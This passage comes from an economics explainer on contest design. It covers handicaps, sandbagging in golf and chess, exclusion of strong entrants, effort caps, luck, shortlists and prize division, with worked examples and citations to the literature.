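If organisers base handicaps on past results, losing one contest can earn a competitor money in a later one. Suppose Vera and Paul enter two lottery contests, the second of which has the usual $600 prize. The organiser knows that one of them is twice as fast as the other, but not which, so whoever loses the first contest gets a doubled score in the second.

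If Vera wins the first contest, the doubling makes the second one even. She spends $150 for an even chance of winning $600, an average gain of $150. If she loses the first contest, she is twice as fast as Paul and has her score doubled. She wins the second contest four times in five and spends $96, for an average gain of $384. Losing the first contest therefore raises her average gain from the second by $234.

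If the first prize is less than $234, Vera should lose on purpose. With a first prize of $200, for example, she writes no tests and Paul can win by writing one. With a first prize of $600, she still wants to win, but less than before. Paul also has less reason to win, because he gains $126 more from the second contest if he loses the first. Together they write 144 tests in the first contest, compared with 200 without a handicap.

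### Favouring past winners or past losers

The organiser could instead take whoever wins the first contest and double that winner's score in the second. This makes winning the first contest worth more than its prize, but it can leave the second very uneven. Here are the results for two $600 contests. In the last column, Vera is ten times as fast as Paul, and the organiser multiplies the first winner's score by ten instead of two.

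| Rule for the second contest | Total tests, Vera twice as fast | Total tests, Vera ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 400 | 109 |
| Favour the first loser | 337 | 166 |
| Favour the first winner | 421 | 87 |

Ridlon and Shin (2013), whose work Chowdhury and colleagues summarise, studied lottery contests where the organiser cannot tell in advance who is stronger. They found that total effort is highest if the organiser favours the loser of the first contest when the ability gap is large and the winner when it is small. Favouring the loser weakens the incentive to win the first contest, especially for the stronger entrant, but when the gap is large this matters less than making the second contest competitive.

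Meyer (1992), in *Biased Contests and Moral Hazard*, had already argued for favouring the winner of a first contest in the second when the contestants are equally able. A slight bias barely reduces effort in the second contest, but it gives both contestants another reason to win the first. In a pair of lottery contests with equal prizes, multiplying the first winner's score in the second contest by 1.1 raises effort in the first by 4.8% and lowers it in the second by only 0.2%.

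The result is again different in the all-pay auction, where favouring the loser produces more total effort than favouring the winner, according to work by Harbaugh and Ridlon that Chowdhury and colleagues cite.

### Sandbagging in golf and chess

Golf handicaps favour people with poor past results, so they reward sandbagging, which means performing badly on purpose to get a more generous handicap or an easier bracket. Chess has the same problem when tournaments reserve prizes for players below a rating limit. With a K-factor of 20, a player rated 1850 can qualify for an under-1800 prize by losing six games in a row to opponents rated 1850. Online, the player may only need to open a new account.

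A golf index is harder to manipulate because it uses only the best 8 of the last 20 rounds. Ten deliberately terrible rounds would push older good rounds out of the record, but if the golfer's differentials have a standard deviation of 3 strokes, this would raise the index by only about 1.8 strokes. A round also counts only if the golfer plays with at least one other person, who may notice the deliberate bad play.

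The *Rules of Handicapping* also limit how far an index can rise. Once it is 3 strokes above its lowest value of the past year, any further increase is halved, and it can never rise more than 5 strokes above that value. The rules also lower an index by an extra stroke after a round at least 7 strokes better than the index, or by 2 extra strokes if the round is at least 10 strokes better. Club committees can adjust an index too. The USGA's *Local Guidance for Rule 7* advises them to consider how the golfer performs in competitions, whether they submit scores promptly, and whether they have been ill or injured.

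Golf also reduces the reward for cheating. Under the USGA's *Rules of Amateur Status with Guidance Notes* (2024), amateurs may accept up to $1,000 in prize money in competitions without handicaps. In handicap competitions they may accept other prizes up to the same value, but no prize money. Competitions that use handicaps only to sort players into divisions count as handicap competitions, so amateurs cannot win cash by sandbagging into an easier division. The R&A's *Guidance Notes for Rule 3* explain that golfers largely regulate themselves and that cash prizes would put pressure on the handicap system.

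Many American chess tournaments pay cash to the best player below a rating limit. The US Chess Federation therefore sets a floor under each established player's rating, generally 200 points below their highest rating, rounded down to the nearest hundred. A player whose highest rating is 1941 cannot fall below 1700. The floor prevents extreme sandbagging, but the same player could still drop far enough to enter an under-1800 section.

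The prevalence of sandbagging is hard to measure because a deliberately bad performance looks like an ordinary bad one. An unusually good result is not proof either. If 100 honest golfers with indexes between 10 and 15 play in a competition, the USGA's odds imply a 23% chance that at least one of them will beat their index by 7 strokes or more. That person may well win and look like a cheat. Repeated results this good are stronger evidence, since only about one honest golfer in 800 would do this twice in 20 rounds. Even then, the golfer might have improved quickly or recovered from an injury, so counting such cases would not give the number of sandbaggers.

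### Sabotage in horse races

Handicaps can also encourage competitors to sabotage a rival's performance instead of improving their own. In a rank-order tournament, where only the gap between scores matters, taking a point from a rival is worth as much as gaining one. The head start that levelled Vera and Paul's tournament raised the value of one more test by 28%, and would have raised the value of deleting one of the rival's tests by the same amount.

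British horse races can be used to test this, because in some of them the better horses carry extra weight. Brown and Chowdhury (2017), in *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action*, examined 19,635 races from 2011 and 2012 and found more sabotage in the handicap races. Rosenberg found the same in British races from 2019, where handicaps also gave weaker horses a better chance of winning. Handicap races may attract different horses and jockeys, so the handicap itself may not account for the whole difference. But the theory predicts that handicaps increase sabotage, and an organiser who uses one to make a contest closer has more reason to watch for entrants interfering with each other.

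## Excluding or limiting the strongest entrants

Handicaps require an organiser to estimate each entrant's skill, and entrants can distort those estimates. An organiser can instead bar the strongest entrant, cap everyone's effort, or leave more of the result to luck. A strong entrant who expects to be barred can still sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to stay in. Caps and luck give nobody a reason to do this because they apply equally to everyone.

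### Barring the strongest entrant

Barring the strongest entrant can raise total effort in an all-pay auction. This is called the exclusion principle, which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to a 1993 paper by Baye, Kovenock and de Vries. Suppose three people value a prize at 100, 50 and 49. The third makes no effort and the other two compete as if they were alone, so total effort averages 37.5. If the organiser bars the person who values the prize at 100, the remaining two are almost equal, and average total effort rises to 48.5.

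When the two strongest people in the field have values v₁ and v₂, with v₁ the larger, total effort is at most

(v₂/2) × (1 + v₂/v₁)

This gives 25 × 1.5 = 37.5 with the strongest entrant and 24.5 × 1.98 = 48.5 without. The organiser gains from the exclusion because the strongest entrant would keep a net gain of 50, while the remaining entrants together keep only 1 of the 49.5 that the prize is worth on average to the winner.

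The gain from barring the strongest entrant depends on leaving two closely matched people. If the top two entrants value the prize at 100 and 50, barring the strongest raises total effort only if the third values it at more than about 41. The strongest entrant need not be far ahead, however. If the other two value the prize at 50 and 49, barring the strongest raises total effort whenever that entrant values it at more than about 53.

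Sometimes an organiser has to bar more than one entrant to raise total effort. If four people value the prize at 100, 60, 50 and 50, total effort is 48. Barring only the strongest lowers it to at most 45.8, but barring the two strongest raises it to 50.

### Why exclusion backfires in a lottery contest

Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, showed that the exclusion principle does not apply to lottery contests. The table compares the two kinds of contest for values of 100, 50 and 49, using averages where entrants randomise:

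| Contest | Strongest entrant's effort | Second entrant's effort | Third entrant's effort | Total effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction, all three | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 37.5 | 29.2 |
| All-pay auction, strongest barred | – | 24.5 | 24.0 | 48.5 | 32.5 |
| Lottery contest, all three | 23.9 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 23.9 |
| Lottery contest, strongest barred | – | 12.5 | 12.2 | 24.7 | 12.5 |

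In both contests, the strongest entrant discourages the other two. In the all-pay auction, the strongest entrant contributes 25 units of effort but reduces the others' combined effort by 36. In the lottery contest, the others still win sometimes, so their combined effort falls by only 9, while the strongest entrant adds 23.9. Barring the strongest entrant from the lottery contest would therefore reduce total effort by about 15 units.

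The effect on the best entry also depends on the type of contest. In the all-pay auction, barring the strongest entrant raises the average highest effort from 29.2 to 32.5, because two evenly matched people compete harder. In the lottery contest, barring the strongest entrant nearly halves the highest effort.

These figures assume that skill only reduces the effort needed to produce the same work. If the strongest entrant can produce something that the others could not produce with any amount of effort, an organiser who bars them loses it in either contest. An organiser who wants the best single result therefore has less reason to exclude anyone than the all-pay figures suggest.

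### Objections to exclusion

Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, argue that an organiser should change the rule for winning instead of barring the strongest entrant. Under their rule, the strongest entrant must beat everyone else by a set margin to win, which amounts to giving the others a head start. With values of 100, 50 and 49 and a margin of just under 50, total effort is close to 87.5, compared with 75 from score weights and 48.5 from exclusion. They prove that, with the best margin, barring the strongest entrant never increases total effort. The organiser also needs to know only the two highest values, whereas choosing whom to bar can require knowing everyone's.

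Exclusion also performed poorly in the laboratory experiments of Fehr and Schmid (2018), *Exclusion in all‐pay auctions*. Barring the strongest bidder did not benefit the organizer, even in contests where theory predicted that it would. The strongest bidders bid more than the model predicted, giving up a substantial part of their expected gain to reduce their risk of losing.

The example above suggests why the prediction is fragile. If the rivals follow the equilibrium, the strongest entrant expects a net gain of 50 from any effort between 0 and 50. Always giving 50 therefore doesn't reduce their expected gain, and it makes them practically certain to win. If they play safe like this, their effort alone exceeds the 48.5 the organiser could get by barring them.

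### Caps on effort

An organiser can also keep the strongest entrant but limit how much anyone may do, for example by capping spending or hours of work. Such a cap can raise total effort. Che and Gale showed this in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), using an all-pay auction in which two lobbyists compete for a political favour.

Suppose the lobbyists value the favour at 100 and 50, and nobody may spend more than 24. If both spend 24, they tie and each has an even chance of winning. That chance is worth 50 to the strong lobbyist and 25 to the weak one, so neither wants to drop out, and the cap prevents either from spending more. Together they spend 48, compared with 37.5 without a cap.

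| Cap on each entrant's effort | Total effort | Highest effort | Strong entrant's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 29.2 | 75% |
| 30 | 37.5 | 27.0 | 75% |
| 24 | 48 | 24 | 50% |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 15 | 30 | 15 | 50% |

A cap of 30 does not change either entrant's average effort, because an even chance of winning is not worth 30 to the weak entrant. Both entrants still randomise. The strong one exerts an effort of exactly 30 in 80% of contests and at most 10 in the rest. The weak one exerts no effort in half of contests, 30 in 40% and at most 10 in the remaining 10%. Only caps between 18.75 and 25 raise total effort.

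Every cap in the table lowers the highest effort, even the ones that raise total effort. Caps are therefore a poor choice for an organiser who wants the best single result. A cap low enough to change total effort also makes the strong entrant less likely to win.

A cap can, however, bring in more people. If three people value the prize at 100, 50 and 49, and the cap is 16, a one-in-three chance of winning is worth at least 16.3 to each of them, so all three give 16. Total effort is then 48, almost as much as the organiser could get from the other two by barring the strongest.

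Fang showed that a cap on effort does not raise total effort in a lottery contest. If the strong entrant values the prize at 100 and the weak entrant values it at 50, a cap of 20 lowers the strong entrant's effort from 22.2 to 20 but raises the weak entrant's only from 11.1 to 11.6, so total effort falls from 33.3 to 31.6. The weak entrant already had a reasonable chance of winning, so limiting the strong one adds little to the weak entrant's incentive.

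Che and Gale note that spending on US congressional races doubled after Congress limited campaign contributions. They acknowledge that this does not prove their theory, because other things changed over the same period and donors could partly get around the limits.

### Caps that entrants can break

People sometimes exceed a cap and accept the penalty. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, give the example of the Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak, whose party was fined $3.2 million in 1999 for breaking campaign finance limits. They show that if a cap only makes further spending more expensive, without preventing it, it does not change lobbyists' total spending, including penalties.

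To see why, suppose each lobbyist first chooses a total outlay, including any fine. If both face the same costs and fines, the one with the larger outlay still contributes more and wins. The cap changes how the outlay is split between contributions and fines, but not the competition over who pays more. A rigid cap does change that competition, because the strong lobbyist cannot outspend a weak one who contributes up to the limit.

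Che and Gale (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, a reply under the same main title, accepted this point but showed that a cap people can break may still raise total costs when the competitors have different costs, and does so if it narrows the gap between them. Suppose two people value a prize at 100, and each unit of work costs the strong one 1 and the weak one 2. The organiser sets a limit of 30 units and charges either person a penalty of 1 for each unit above it. The 31st unit now costs the strong entrant 2 instead of 1, and the weak entrant 3 instead of 2. The strong entrant's proportional advantage shrinks, and the pair's total cost rises from 50 to 56.7.

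Useful work rises less than total costs do, from 37.5 units to 37.9, because about two thirds of the extra cost consists of penalties. The increase in total costs also depends on the type of penalty. If the penalty is a fine, and the weak entrant finds it twice as hard as the strong one to raise the money, total costs do not change.

Competitors may also respond to a cap by putting more into things it does not cover. Che and Gale show that this too can make a contest more even, if the strong entrant relies more on what the cap limits. A spending cap, for instance, mainly restricts a lobbyist who is good at raising money. If the strong entrant's advantage comes from something else, the same cap could have little effect or even help them.

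### Limiting the strongest firm in research contests

A buyer who wants an invention faces a similar choice between excluding the most capable firm and limiting it. *Optimal Design of Research Contests* (Che and Gale, 2003) considers a buyer who cannot write an enforceable contract based on effort or quality and cannot charge firms to take part. In a large class of contests, the best approach is to invite two suppliers to innovate and then let each bid the prize it wants for its innovation, so that the buyer can weigh quality against price.

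Che and Gale find that if one supplier is more efficient than the other, the buyer should handicap the efficient one. This fits Gale and Stegeman's argument that an organiser who can choose the rules freely can usually do better by including the strongest entrant than by barring them.

### Luck as a leveller

Leaving more to luck gives weaker entrants a better chance without treating anyone differently. An organiser might do this by shortening a match or using fewer judges. Sahm (2022), in *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*, gives further examples, including technical limits in car racing and the size of the ball in table tennis.

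Fang compared the lottery contest with the all-pay auction, where luck plays no part. With two entrants and no handicaps, the lottery contest produces more total effort if

v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂) > v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₁)

which simplifies to v₂ < (√2 − 1)v₁. The weaker entrant's value must therefore be below about 41% of the stronger one's. With values of 100 and 50, the all-pay auction does better, by 37.5 to 33.3. With 100 and 30, the lottery contest does better, by 23.1 to 19.5. Chowdhury and colleagues summarise this result as applying when the top two values are sufficiently close, but their own formula requires them to be far apart. So does the account of Fang's result by Epstein, Mealem and Nitzan, in *Lotteries vs. All-Pay Auctions in Fair and Biased Contests*.

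Additional entrants can make the lottery contest the better choice even when the top two entrants' values are closer. With values of 100, 50 and 49, for example, the lottery is better unless the organiser bars the strongest entrant.

An organiser who can adjust the exponent r in the Tullock formula, where a lower r means more luck, does not have to choose between these two contests. The table shows total effort for a gap of 2 to 1 and a gap of 6 to 1:

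| r | Total effort, values 100 and 50 | Strong entrant's chance, values 100 and 50 | Total effort, values 100 and 16.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.2 | 59% | 12.0 |
| 0.861 | 29.6 | 64% | 14.6 |
| 1 (lottery contest) | 33.3 | 67% | 14.3 |
| 1.383 | 41.6 | 72% | 10.8 |
| 1.6 | 38.7 | 74% | 10.0 |
| 2 or more | 37.5 | 75% | 9.7 |

If r is very low, effort barely affects the result, so neither entrant works hard. Raising r makes effort more worthwhile, but eventually the weak entrant's chances become so poor that they cut back, which lets the strong one cut back too. With values of 100 and 50, total effort peaks at about r = 1.383, the highest r at which the weak entrant is willing to compete every time. With a gap of 6 to 1, it peaks at about 0.861. Wang (2010), in *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests*, and Sahm both find that when the gap is larger, total effort is highest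 when luck matters more.

Epstein and colleagues prove that, for any two unequal entrants without handicaps, a Tullock contest with some value of r below 2 produces more total effort than the all-pay auction. This advantage disappears if the organiser can also use score weights, so luck is mainly a substitute for handicaps. With weights, the best Tullock contest has r = 2 and produces the same total effort as the best all-pay auction.

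Luck also makes the strongest entrant less likely to win. Sahm finds that an organiser who wants to pick the stronger of two people should set r to at least 2. When the gap between them is 2 to 1, increasing r from 1.383 to 2 raises the stronger entrant's chance of winning from 72% to 75% but lowers total effort by about a tenth.

For an organiser who wants the most effort from the winner, Sahm again recommends an r below 2. The calculation behind this advice multiplies each entrant's average effort by their overall chance of winning. This understates the winner's effort when entrants randomise, because they tend to win when they happen to have worked harder. With values of 100 and 50, the winner's effort averages 29.2 in the all-pay auction, compared with 23.9 at r = 1.383. With a gap of 6 to 1, some luck raises the winner's effort, to about 10.8 when r is close to 0.97, compared with 8.8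 in the all-pay auction.

In larger fields, luck encourages wider participation. Chowdhury and colleagues report Cornes and Hartley's result that, when r is above 1 and nobody randomises, at most r/(r − 1) entrants make any effort. The limit is three entrants at r = 1.5 and eleven at r = 1.1, where luck matters more. An organiser who wants many people to contribute may therefore accept more luck than one who cares only about total effort.

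### Shortlists

A shortlist keeps the strongest applicants and turns away the rest, which is the opposite of what the exclusion principle recommends. Liu and colleagues favour shortlisting. They recommend a shortlist of two if the organiser wants to maximise the highest individual effort, and at most about 32% of a large field if the organiser wants to maximise total effort. Applicants in their model know only their own ability, but those who make the shortlist learn that their rivals must also be strong.

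The gains they report are too large to be possible. With a fixed prize budget, they find that a shortlist of two raises the highest effort by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of applicants. The shortlist that maximizes total effort raises it by a factor proportional to the number of applicants. But applicants can choose to make no effort, so on average they will not spend more than they expect to win, and their combined expected costs cannot exceed the prize budget. Since ability has an upper limit in the model, a fixed budget limits effort however many people apply.

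Suppose, for example, that ten people apply, with abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the cost of effort is its amount divided by ability. The organiser admits the best two, who compete for a prize of 100. The usual way to find an equilibrium is to look for efforts that nobody would want to raise or lower slightly. Here that method gives an applicant with an ability of almost 1 an effort costing about 166, which is more than the prize. That person would do better to make no effort, so these efforts are not an equilibrium. The figures of two entrants and 32% are therefore not a sound basis for choosing the size of a shortlist.

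Simpler cases give less reason to restrict entry. If the organiser knows that three people value the prize at 100, 50 and 49, shortlisting the top two changes nothing in an all-pay auction, because the third person would not compete anyway. In a lottery contest, the same shortlist lowers total effort from 39.7 to 33.3. If the organiser cannot tell applicants apart, Gale and Stegeman conclude that it is best to admit as many as possible. For example, if applicants' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, increasing the number of entrants in an all-pay auction from two to ten raises average total effort from 33 to 82 and the average highest effort from 25 to 45.

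Gale and Stegeman suggest a more practical reason for shortlists. Judging many entries takes time, and people who have to spend money to take part may want better prizes. A rough first screening can reduce both the judging time and the prizes needed, even if it does not make anyone work harder.

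## Dividing the prize money

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how an organiser should divide £100 between the first and second prizes in a competition, and proposed a ratio of three to one. Moldovanu and Sela, who quote the question, call his answer somewhat arbitrary because he never said what the organiser wanted. The question matters most to organisers who cannot handicap or exclude anyone. The division applies to every entrant, but it affects the incentives of strong and weak entrants differently.

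### Whose effort each prize changes

A larger first prize always encourages effort, but second and later prizes can raise or lower it, according to a survey by Sisak (2009), in *Multiple-Prize Contests*. Moldovanu and Sela's model, in which each entrant knows only their own ability and the highest effort wins, helps to explain why. Suppose again that three entrants have costs per unit of effort spread evenly between ½ and 1, and that the organiser has 100 to give away:

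| Entrant's cost per unit of effort | Effort with one prize of 100 | Effort with two prizes of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (most able) | 154.5 | 61.4 |
| 0.60 | 88.7 | 57.8 |
| 0.75 | 30.1 | 42.5 |
| 0.90 | 4.3 | 18.9 |

The most able entrants expect to come first, so a second prize mainly reduces what they lose by coming second. Less able entrants are more likely to come second than first, so they have more to gain from a second prize than from a larger first prize. In this example, about 63% of entrants work harder when there are two prizes. But the others reduce their effort so much that average total effort falls from 136 to 116. The average highest effort falls even further, from 85 to 54.

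Moldovanu and Sela prove that a single prize produces the most total effort if each unit of effort is as hard as the last (linear costs) or easier (concave costs). This holds for any distribution of ability, as long as every entrant's ability is drawn from the same one.

### When each further unit costs more

Several prizes may be better if costs are convex, meaning that each further unit of effort is harder than the last, as the tenth hour of work in a day is usually harder than the first. The most able entrants already work so hard that extra effort is very hard for them, so they cut back only slightly when the first prize shrinks. Weaker entrants do little to begin with, so doing more is easy for them.

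Moldovanu and Sela illustrate this with the same three entrants, but with costs that rise with the square of effort. The division that maximises total effort gives about 63 to first place and 37 to second. It raises total effort by about 4% compared with a single prize, but lowers the average highest effort by 12%. In this example, an organiser who will use only the best entry should therefore offer one prize.

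*Turning Up the Heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020) shows that more unequal prizes lower effort in contests among equally able people with convex costs. Suppose three such people compete for a fund of 100, prizes go to the highest efforts, and an effort of e costs e². Total effort averages 15.0 with a single prize and 16.7 with two prizes of 50.

With either one prize or two, competition drives the entrants to spend as much on effort, in total, as the whole fund is worth, on average. With a single prize, each entrant's effort is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. With two prizes, it never exceeds 7.1 and is usually in the upper half of its range. When costs are convex, each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, so the same spending produces less effort when effort varies more. This disadvantage disappears when costs are linear. Moldovanu and Sela cite a result by Barut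 and Kovenock that how the fund is divided then makes no difference to total effort among equals, as long as last place earns nothing.

The case for several prizes also depends on whether entrants can choose how much risk to take. A researcher, for instance, might choose between a safe project and a long shot. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) let contestants choose both their risk and their effort. They find that a single prize then maximises expected effort for a wide variety of costs, including convex ones, so convex costs alone don't justify a second prize.

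### When entrants know who is stronger

The argument for a second prize changes if entrants know that one of them is far ahead. Szymanski and Valletti (2004), in *Incentive effects of second prizes*, show that a second prize can then raise total effort in a contest among three people. Chowdhury and colleagues report their formula for a Tullock contest with one strong entrant and two equally weak ones. The first prize should be this share of the fund:

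(2 + r)/(2 + 2r)

In a lottery contest, where r = 1, the first prize's share is three quarters, which is Galton's ratio of three to one. This division is best only in the limit, when the strong entrant is overwhelmingly better. The two weak entrants then compete almost entirely for second place, and each makes an effort proportional to b, the second prize's share of the fund. The strong entrant's effort depends on their effort and on the difference between the prizes, 1 − 2b. In a lottery contest, it is proportional to √(b(1 − 2b)), which is highest when b is one quarter.

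With smaller gaps, a second prize should be smaller or absent. The table shows total effort in a lottery contest. The values are what the whole fund would be worth to each entrant, and each prize is worth its share of that:

| Division of the fund | Values 100, 50 and 50 | Values 100, 10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One prize | 40.0 | 9.5 |
| 84% and 16% | 36.1 | 11.4 |
| 75% and 25% | 33.5 | 11.0 |
| 50% and 50% | 25.7 | 7.9 |

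A second prize raises total effort here only if the strong entrant values the prize fund more than about 3.2 times as much as the others do. If the strong entrant values it ten times as much, the best split is about 84% for first prize and 16% for second. A three-to-one split is therefore a poor general rule for contests with one strong entrant.

As r rises and luck matters less, the formula gives more equal prizes. In the limit, the first prize is one half, meaning two equal prizes, although Chowdhury and colleagues describe the limit as a single prize. Equal prizes can also increase effort in the all-pay auction. With values of 100, 50 and 50, a single prize produces total effort of 36.2 if the two weak entrants behave alike, and two equal prizes produce 47.9. Halving the top prize halves the strong entrant's net gain, from 50 to 25, and the second prize gives the two weak entrants something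 to compete for even when the strong one beats them both. This agrees with Cohen and Sela's finding in *Allocation of Prizes in Asymmetric Allpay Auctions* that several prizes can maximise total effort when everyone knows the differences between entrants.

In Szymanski and Valletti's analysis, a single prize draws more effort than two when two entrants are strong and one is weak. Suppose the fund is worth 100 to each strong entrant and 10 to the weak one. In a lottery contest with one prize, the strong entrants each put in effort worth 25 and the weak one stays out. If the organiser divides the fund into prizes worth 75 and 25 to the strong entrants, the weak one still stays out, so each strong entrant is certain of at least 25. They compete only for the difference of 50, and each puts in effort worth 12.5.

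*The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* (Cohen, Lagziel and colleagues, 2023) finds the same behaviour when the highest effort always wins. It also shows that a second prize can favour the apparent underdog if contestants want different prizes. In its example, a firm has management posts in New York and Tel Aviv. If two candidates care only about New York, a third who would be almost as happy in Tel Aviv may be the only one who can expect a net gain.

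### Reserving a prize for weaker entrants

An organiser who can identify the weaker entrants can reserve some of the money for them while still letting them compete for the main prize. Unlike an ordinary second prize, a reserved prize gives strong entrants nothing if they lose the main prize. Weaker entrants can win both prizes with the same work. Dahm and Esteve-González (2018), in *Affirmative Action Through Extra Prizes*, give the example of the Catalan film *Black Bread*, which won best film at both the Spanish Goya awards and the Catalan Gaudí awards.

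A reserved prize draws more than a token effort only if at least two people compete for it. Suppose a lottery contest has one strong entrant who values the prize fund at 100 and one weak entrant who values it at 50. If the organiser reserves 10% of the fund for the weak entrant, that person can collect it with almost no effort, and the smaller main prize lowers total effort from 33.3 to 30.

When there are two weak entrants, money reserved for them makes them compete with each other, and their extra effort also puts pressure on the strong entrant. If the entrants' values are 100, 10 and 10, reserving 36% of the fund raises total effort in a lottery contest from 9.5 to 14.0. The strong entrant's effort rises from 8.6 to 10.9, even though the main prize is smaller. With values of 100, 50 and 50, the best share to reserve is only 9.5%, which raises total effort from 40.0 to 40.5. In this three-person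 contest, reserving some money raises total effort whenever the strong entrant's value is more than 1.5 times the others'. For more general sets of entrants, Dahm and Esteve-González find that reserved prizes raise total effort when skill gaps are intermediate.

The gains are larger in an all-pay auction, which Dahm (2018), in *Semi-Targeted All-Pay Auctions*, analyses for one strong entrant and two equally weak ones. These are the results for values of 100, 50 and 50:

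| Share of the fund reserved for the weak | Total effort |
|---|---|
| None | 36.2 |
| 25% | 50.9 |
| 40% | 59.4 |
| Just under 50% | 64.6 |
| More than 50% | 50.0 |

If more than half of the prize fund is reserved for weaker entrants, the strong entrant stays out and the result is the same as barring them. Dahm calls the gain from smaller reserved prizes a partial exclusion principle, because excluding the strongest entrant from part of the fund works better than excluding them completely. The best share to reserve is the largest that doesn't drive the strong entrant away, so an organiser who is unsure about the skill gap should reserve less.

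Dahm's opening example is the Booker Prize, which for years was open only to novelists from Britain, Ireland, the Commonwealth and Zimbabwe. They also competed with American and other writers for readers. When the organisers opened the prize to all novels in English published worldwide, the novelist Julian Barnes objected that unknown writers would no longer have a chance.

### Evidence on quotas

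A quota, which reserves some of the winning places for a group, gives that group similar incentives. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a field experiment by Cotton and co-authors that imitated American university admissions. Disadvantaged students used a practice website more than twice as much under a quota as without one, and their average test scores improved. But students who found learning easier put in less effort.

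Perceived fairness may also matter. In a laboratory experiment by Ip and co-authors, also covered in the survey, a quota for women raised average effort when women were as well suited to the job as men but faced discrimination. Without discrimination, it lowered total effort. The standard models would not predict this from prize money alone. In another experiment cited by Chowdhury and colleagues, Fallucchi and Quercia found that reserved prizes lost some of their benefit when participants could retaliate against each other, which resentment could also explain.

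### Paying in proportion to performance

An organiser can also divide the fund among entrants in proportion to their effort. For entrants who care only about their average winnings, this creates the same incentives as a lottery contest, since 20% of the money is worth as much to them as a 20% chance of all of it. Comparing proportional payment with a single prize for the best performer is therefore the same as comparing a lottery contest with an all-pay auction, as discussed earlier. With two entrants, proportional payment produces more total effort than the single prize only if the skill gap is large.

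Chowdhury and colleagues compare two studies of proportional prizes. In a randomised trial among salaried childcare workers in India, Singh and Masters (2020) found that dividing the bonus fund in proportion to each worker's measured gains improved children's health more than paying only the top performers. The improvement came from lower-ranked workers and lasted. In a laboratory experiment with equally matched participants, by contrast, Cason and co-authors (2020) found that a single prize for the winner produced more total effort than proportional payment.

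Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the difference to skill, because proportional payment gives lower-ranked people a reason to keep trying. That is plausible, but the studies also differ in many other ways. For example, one measured the health of children in the care of experienced staff, and the other measured choices in a laboratory. A trial that varied both the skill gap and the payment rule would test the explanation better.

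Sports leagues face the same choice when they divide television revenue. Palomino and Sákovics, whose work the survey also describes, argue that because European leagues compete with each other for star players, they should pay successful teams more. Equal shares would give teams little reason to bid for stars. But if the champion took everything, teams that failed to sign a star would have little reason to compete.

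### Spreading the money over several rounds

The organiser of a contest with several rounds can award some of the money before the end, which is especially useful when a single final prize would leave the weaker entrant with no hope from the start. Suppose each round of a best-of-three series is an all-pay auction, and the final prize is worth 100 to the strong entrant and 50 to the weak one. If the weak entrant won the first round, winning the second would be worth 50 to each of them, and they would compete so hard that neither could expect a net gain. Winning the first round is therefore worth nothing to the weak entrant, who makes no effort, and the strong entrant wins the series with almost no effort.

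If the organiser instead awards a third of the fund for each round and nothing for the series, the rounds become three separate contests with a combined total effort of 37.5. Sela and Tsahi prove in *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Best-of-Three All-Pay Auctions* that when players are unequal, awarding some prize money for the first or second round always produces more total effort than a single final prize. When players are equal, the division does not affect total effort.

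Some evidence comes from the Davis Cup, an international team tennis competition in which two countries play up to five matches against each other. Chowdhury and colleagues report that Iqbal and Krumer studied the fourth match and found that before 2009 favourites won it more often if their team was ahead than if it was behind. After players began to earn individual ranking points for each win in 2009, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The points gave players on the trailing team something to play for besides the team result.

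The best timing changes if an early win makes the winner stronger later, for example by bringing in money or staff. In Clark and Nilssen's two-round model, which the survey describes, the organiser should spend the whole fund on the first round if the initial skill gap is large, and on the second if it is moderate. So an organiser would need to know how much an early win helps, as well as who is stronger at the start.

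### Choosing a division for each aim

The table compares the main ways of dividing the prize money for values of 100, 50 and 50, again assuming that the two weaker entrants behave alike. An organiser who wants more people to contribute can use the weaker entrants' combined effort as a rough guide to which division suits that aim.

| Contest and prizes | Total effort | Highest effort | Combined effort of the weaker two |
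|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest, one prize | 40.0 | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| Lottery contest, 75% and 25% | 33.5 | 17.2 | 16.3 |
| Lottery contest, 9.5% reserved | 40.5 | 22.4 | 18.1 |
| All-pay auction, one prize | 36.2 | 27.2 | 13.8 |
| All-pay auction, 75% and 25% | 42.4 | 25.2 | 20.1 |
| All-pay auction, two equal prizes | 47.9 | 22.6 | 27.1 |
| All-pay auction, just under 50% reserved | 64.6 | 34.7 | 35.4 |

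An ordinary second prize lowers the highest effort in both contests, even where it raises total effort. A prize reserved for weaker entrants does better than an ordinary second prize on all three measures, and in the all-pay auction it also raises the highest effort. But unlike an ordinary second prize, it requires the organiser to decide who counts as weak, which gives entrants a reason to sandbag. Neither kind of prize is enough by itself for an organiser who wants a wide range of results, because weaker entrants can work harder and still produce the same things as everyone else.

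## Separate brackets for different skill levels

Even with reserved prizes, weaker entrants compete with stronger ones for the main prize. An organiser can separate them completely by running a bracket, a contest with its own prizes, for each range of skill. Everyone then faces rivals near their own level, but competes for a smaller prize unless the organiser finds more money.

### Four entrants, one contest or two

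Suppose four people value a prize fund at 100, 100, 50 and 50, and the highest effort wins, as in an all-pay auction. In a single contest for the whole fund, the two strong entrants spend 100 between them on average. The weak entrants stay out, because they would have to outdo two strong rivals at once. The organiser could instead hold two contests for half the fund each, pairing people either with their equals or with their opposites:

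| Arrangement | Total effort | From the strong pair | From the weak pair | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One contest | 100 | 100 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Two skill brackets | 75 | 50 | 25 | 34.2 |
| Two mixed pairs | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 18.5 |

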